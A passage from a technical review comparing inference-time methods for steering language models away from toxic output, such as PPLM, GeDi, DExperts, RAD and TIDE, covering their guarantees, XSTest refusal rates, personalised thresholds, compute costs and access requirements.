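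Einbinder and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random noise to the value estimates, but they ran exponential weighting too weakly for noise to affect it much. At λ = 0.2, the largest possible difference in value changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by only 22%. The filter gave more harmless answers than exponential weighting in 14 of 15 settings because it started higher, not because noise affected it less. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the heaviest noise lowered the filter's harmless share from 93.5% to 87.5%, while exponential weighting stayed at 79.5%.

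### Refusals of harmless questions

Chat models intervene unnecessarily most visibly when they refuse a harmless question. Lin and Zhang measured this with the harmless questions in XSTest, many of which sound dangerous. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6.0% without control, 4.0% with ARGS, 3.6% with GGRO and 2.0% with SEA, the gradient-based method that adjusts a whole answer. A smaller Llama model refused 1.6%, 1.6%, 1.2% and 3.2%, in the same order. The differences amount to a few questions each, and the ranking of ARGS and SEA reversed between models.

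Control reduced refusals on the larger model, perhaps because the reward model also rewards helpful answers. But the refusal rate doesn't measure whether answers are garbled or irrelevant, and SEA had the lowest helpfulness score of any method in the same study.

### Could gradient-based steering have the same guarantee?

The guarantees for steering mostly concern the size of a change or where the hidden state ends up. Tran and colleagues prove that BarrierSteer keeps hidden states within a learned safe region, if that region is correct. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes how to find the least disruptive change that achieves a chosen amount of steering. Neither result limits how often a method changes a safe answer.

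*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) comes closer with a method that needs no gradients during generation. It leaves a hidden state alone if a linear classifier's score for it is within an allowed range, and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings the score into that range. In the earlier two-number example, the state (1, 0) scored 0.6. If the minimum allowed score were 1, the smallest correction would be to add (0.24, 0.32) to the state. The method guarantees that the corrected state's score is within the range, but a guarantee about the text itself requires much stricter assumptions.

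Conformal calibration could supply the missing limit on how many safe answers a method disturbs, because it depends only on when the method first acts. BarrierSteer acts only when a state's safety score falls below a threshold, which Tran and colleagues set to zero. One could record the lowest score in each of several hundred safe answers and choose the threshold so that BarrierSteer would have disturbed only 5% of them, though nobody seems to have tried this.

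PPLM changes the stored keys and values at every token, so it would first need a rule for when to leave text unchanged. TIDE has a stopping rule, but the algorithm Saglam and Kalogerias published first checks it after changing the prompt's embeddings once, so it alters even prompts whose original continuation was harmless. Checking the original continuation first would fix this.

### People disagree about what to suppress

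All these measures depend on there being a correct answer to whether a text is harmful, but the DeepMind raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tried to adapt control to individual users. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and built a profile of each person's sensitivity to six categories, including insults, profanity and threats. A person's sensitivity to a category is

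s = Σ d · τ / Σ d

where τ is an answer's Perspective score in that category and d is 1 minus the person's rating divided by 100. Suppose two answers score 0.8 and 0.1 for profanity. Someone who rates them 20 and 90 gets a sensitivity of 0.72, and someone who rates them 90 and 20 gets 0.18. A single threshold would either let through text that the first person dislikes or block text that the second prefers.

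The researchers tested seven methods on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. One was a form of weighted decoding that subtracts a classifier's toxicity scores for each candidate token from its logit, weighted by the user's sensitivities. None of the seven used gradients during generation. On average, each method narrowed the gap between the toxicity scores of its answers and those of the user's favorite answer by 28% to 47%. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt narrowed the gap most, but this mostly made answers milder for everyone. Weighted decoding narrowed it by 34% and was better at targeting the categories each user minded most. Results varied between groups, and one prompt-rewriting method moved answers further from the preferences of mixed-race users.

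The profiles are a rough measure of what people want. Someone who saw only answers scoring 0.8 would get a sensitivity of 0.8 whether they liked or hated them, so part of the variation reflects what people saw. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that Perspective's errors with dialect and identity terms carry over into the profiles. Asking people which answers they want blocked would avoid both problems, and their replies could also supply the safe examples for calibrating a personal threshold.

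## What does each method cost, and what access does it need?

In published timings, PPLM took 50 to 270 times as long as uncontrolled generation, while GeDi and DExperts took at most about four times as long. PPLM also needs access to the base model's internals, so only someone who runs the model can use it. Weighted decoding can work through a commercial interface if the interface returns token probabilities.

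### Counting the work per token

Deng and Raffel estimated how much arithmetic each method needs. A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N non-embedding parameters. That is 1.42 billion operations for GPT-2 Large and 0.17 billion for GPT-2 Small. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass.

The estimate that PPLM takes four times the compute of ordinary generation assumes one update per token. With m updates, PPLM runs m forward and m backward passes, then a final forward pass. Counting each backward pass as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to 3m + 1 forward passes, or 10 for three updates and 31 for the ten used in detoxification. The toxicity classifier also looks one token ahead, which adds another forward and backward pass to each update and raises the total for detoxification to about 61. An implementation could save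 about a third of this by not computing gradients for the model's weights, which the count includes but PPLM doesn't need.

Weighted decoding leaves the base model's single forward pass as it is and adds the cost of scoring:

- GeDi runs one class-conditional model twice per token.
- DExperts runs two extra models once each.
- RAD runs its reward model once for each candidate, usually 20 times per token.
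- FUDGE scores 200 candidates, which is affordable because its classifier is a small recurrent network.

RAD would need far more computation without its cache of earlier calculations. For a 100-token answer with 20 candidates per step, the reward model processes 2,000 tokens with the cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every candidate, a total of 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 101,000 tokens. However, Deng and Raffel note that copying the cache for each candidate slows generation.

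The reward model in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* reads the text so far and scores every possible next token in one pass, instead of scoring each candidate separately. The compute it needs therefore doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

### A 100-token answer

The table applies these counts to a 100-token answer from GPT-2 Large, leaving out the prompt. One unit is the computation in one forward pass through GPT-2 Large.

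| Method | Work |
|---|---|
| No control | 100 |
| One-pass reward model the size of GPT-2 Small | 112 |
| GeDi | 185 |
| DExperts with two GPT-2 Large models | 300 |
| RAD with 20 candidates | 340 |
| PPLM with three updates | 1,000 |
| TIDE | 2,850 |
| PPLM with ten updates, without the look ahead | 3,100 |

The TIDE figure is based on an average of 3.17 rounds of nine completions each, which Saglam and Kalogerias measured on hostile prompts with 20-token continuations. Longer answers might need more rounds.

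TIDE and PPLM need similar amounts of work, but TIDE can finish much sooner. It generates the nine completions of a round in one batch, so on suitable hardware a round takes little longer than a single completion. PPLM's updates have to run one after another because each starts from the result of the last. Among the weighted decoding methods, GeDi and DExperts can run their extra models at the same time as the base model, but RAD needs the base model's shortlist first. Weighted decoding and PPLM can show each word as soon as they choose it, while TIDE has to finish and score a whole answer before showing any of it.

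### Larger base models

Weighted decoding adds proportionally less computation as the base model grows, because the scorer can stay small. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD adds only 3% to the computation of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model if GPT-2 Small supplies the rewards. PPLM's relative overhead does not shrink in this way, because all its passes go through the base model.

RAD gives weaker control in the setup behind the 3% figure. At a strength of 100, it cut toxicity probability by 98% on GPT-2 Large but by only 62% on LLaMA 65B. Deng and Raffel suspect that the rewards are distorted because GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into different tokens, and they recommend using a smaller model from the base model's own family. The smallest LLaMA they tested has 7 billion parameters, and running it on 20 candidates would triple the computation needed for generation. Using two such models for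 DExperts would add only 20%. RAD adds less computation in families with smaller models. For example, scoring 20 candidates with a 1-billion-parameter model adds about 29% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter base model.

### Measured times on GPT-2

Three studies timed PPLM against uncontrolled GPT-2. The table gives their results in seconds per token, assuming that continuations of "up to 20 tokens" were all 20 tokens long.

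| Study | Year | Model that PPLM steered | Uncontrolled GPT-2 | PPLM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | 2020 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.010 | 0.70 | 70 |
| Krause and colleagues | 2020 | GPT-2 XL | 0.060 | 3.12 | 52 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2021 | GPT-2 Large | 0.005 | 1.27 | 270 |

PPLM's times are fairly consistent, rising roughly in proportion to model size. The ratios differ mainly because the times for uncontrolled GPT-2 vary. Gehman and colleagues originally reported 14 seconds per continuation for PPLM and 0.2 for GPT-2, but the GPT-2 figure is for the Small version. Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 Large was 13 times as fast per token as Krause and colleagues' GPT-2 XL, which is only about twice the size. Liu and colleagues may have generated many continuations in one batch with GPT-2 but not with PPLM. The ratio of 52 is closest to the number of passes and is probably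 the best guide to how much longer PPLM takes to generate a single answer.

Krause and colleagues also measured GeDi at 0.095 seconds per token. At these speeds, a 100-token answer from GPT-2 XL would take 6 seconds without control, 9.5 seconds with GeDi and more than 5 minutes with PPLM.

Liu and colleagues timed several methods on one NVIDIA Quadro 6000 graphics processor. The last column shows the ratio expected from the amount of arithmetic alone.

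| Method | Seconds per continuation | Ratio to GPT-2 Large | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.094 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DExperts, two Small models | 0.186 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DExperts, two Medium models | 0.240 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.248 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| DExperts, two Large models | 0.334 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 | 31 |

Small models save less time than you would expect from how little arithmetic they do. One likely reason is that a model runs its layers in sequence, and each layer takes some time however little work it does. Two GPT-2 Small models add 24 layers to GPT-2 Large's 36, which would make generation take 1.7 times as long. For the same reason, RAD's real overhead on LLaMA 65B may well exceed 3%.

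Yang and Klein report a similar gap in speed between FUDGE and PPLM. On a Quadro RTX 6000, FUDGE took at most 15 minutes to generate the 420 texts for their topic test, each 80 tokens long, while PPLM took a few hours.

PPLM's slow speed has limited the evidence on it. It takes 25.39 seconds per continuation, so generating the 250,000 in Liu and colleagues' main toxicity test would have taken 73 days on one processor, compared with 23 hours for the largest version of DExperts. They therefore generated only a tenth as many with PPLM, which still takes about a week.

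### Measured times for TIDE and RAD

Saglam and Kalogerias timed TIDE and RAD in 2026 on their 1,199 hostile prompts. The table gives seconds per prompt.

| Base model | RAD, mean | TIDE, mean | Ratio of means | TIDE, median | TIDE, average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.61 | 4.42 | 7.2 | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 1.17 | 4.54 | 3.9 | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.16 | 2.93 | 2.5 | 1.96 | 1.63 |
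| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.00 | 8.99 | 9.0 | 3.25 | 3.15 |

TIDE took 2.5 to 9 times as long as RAD on average. The medians are much lower than the means because a few prompts needed many rounds. TIDE ran on vLLM, software built to process many requests quickly, while RAD ran on an optimised version of its code that SASA's developers released. The software may therefore explain part of the difference in speed.

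On two sets of less provocative prompts, TIDE needed barely more than one round. But one round on Llama requires 17 completions, and 16 of them are unnecessary if the original continuation was already harmless. Every completion also needs a toxicity score, and Saglam and Kalogerias had to request a larger Perspective quota. After Perspective closes, users will need another scorer, and its running time will add to the total.

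### Preparation

Fine-tuning both DExperts models on one Quadro 6000 took about 16 hours with GPT-2 Large and 3 hours with GPT-2 Small. Most of that time went to the non-toxic expert, which had nine times as much training text. The small models suppressed toxicity just as well, so the extra 13 hours mainly improved fluency. Training GeDi's class-conditional models took less than a day on one processor. Training RAD's reward model took five passes over two million labelled comments.

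For a single small base model, this preparation can take more computation than retraining. The two DExperts models were trained on 102 million tokens, while DAPT, the retraining baseline, used 63 million. With models of equal size, each pass through the DExperts data therefore takes about 60% more computation, and DAPT adds no computation during generation. DExperts saves training time when small models steer a much larger one, or when the same pair steers several base models. Yang and Klein note that FUDGE's classifier can also be reused with any base model that uses the same tokens.

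PPLM needs much less preparation. A word list requires no training, and Dathathri and colleagues' classifiers are tiny. But each new base model needs a new classifier. The step size and number of updates may also need retuning, which takes a long time because PPLM is slow.

TIDE requires no training, but it also needs tuning. Saglam and Kalogerias tried all 126 combinations of six perturbation sizes, three numbers of trials and seven step sizes on roughly 100 of the most toxic prompts for GPT-2. This search would take about 15 hours at TIDE's average speed on GPT-2 Large. They repeated it for each of the other models, rescaling the values to suit that model's embeddings. The best step size ranged from 0.3 on Llama to 1.5 on GPT-2.

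### Who can use each method?

Weighted decoding needs only some of the base model's next-token probabilities. When Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to GPT-3 Ada, OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They reweighted those tokens and sampled from them, which reduced toxicity to about the level of controlled GPT-2.

Weighted decoding is awkward through a commercial model's interface, because the user's program has to choose every token. With a 50-token prompt, a 100-token answer takes 100 requests, each containing all the text so far, for a total of almost 10,000 tokens. GeDi and DExperts also need small models that use the same tokens as the commercial model, and these may not exist.

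Yang and Klein noted in 2021 that PPLM could not be used on GPT-3 because the interface gave no access to gradients. PPLM also changes the stored keys and values, so it needs a copy of the model and software that can run backward passes. Software designed only to serve answers quickly may not support backward passes.

Saglam and Kalogerias describe TIDE as suitable for black-box models because it needs no gradients, hidden states or token probabilities. But it must feed altered embeddings into the model, which a text-only interface cannot accept. Converting them back into words would not help, because that recovers the original prompt. TIDE is therefore for people who run the model themselves or whose provider accepts embeddings as input.

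| What the user can access | Methods available |
|---|---|
| Finished text only | Sampling several answers and discarding unsafe ones |
| A setting for fixed token biases | Vocabulary shift and bans on single tokens |
| Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | GeDi, DExperts, FUDGE and RAD, within that shortlist |
| Embeddings as input | TIDE |
| Hidden states, without backward passes through the model | SASA, RE-Control and BarrierSteer |
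| The whole model, with backward passes | PPLM and BOLT |

The GPT-3 results show what one provider allowed in 2021. Providers can change how many probabilities they return, or stop returning them, and a service built on weighted decoding would stop working. Someone who runs an open model doesn't face that risk and can use any method in the table, so their choice depends on running time and preparation.
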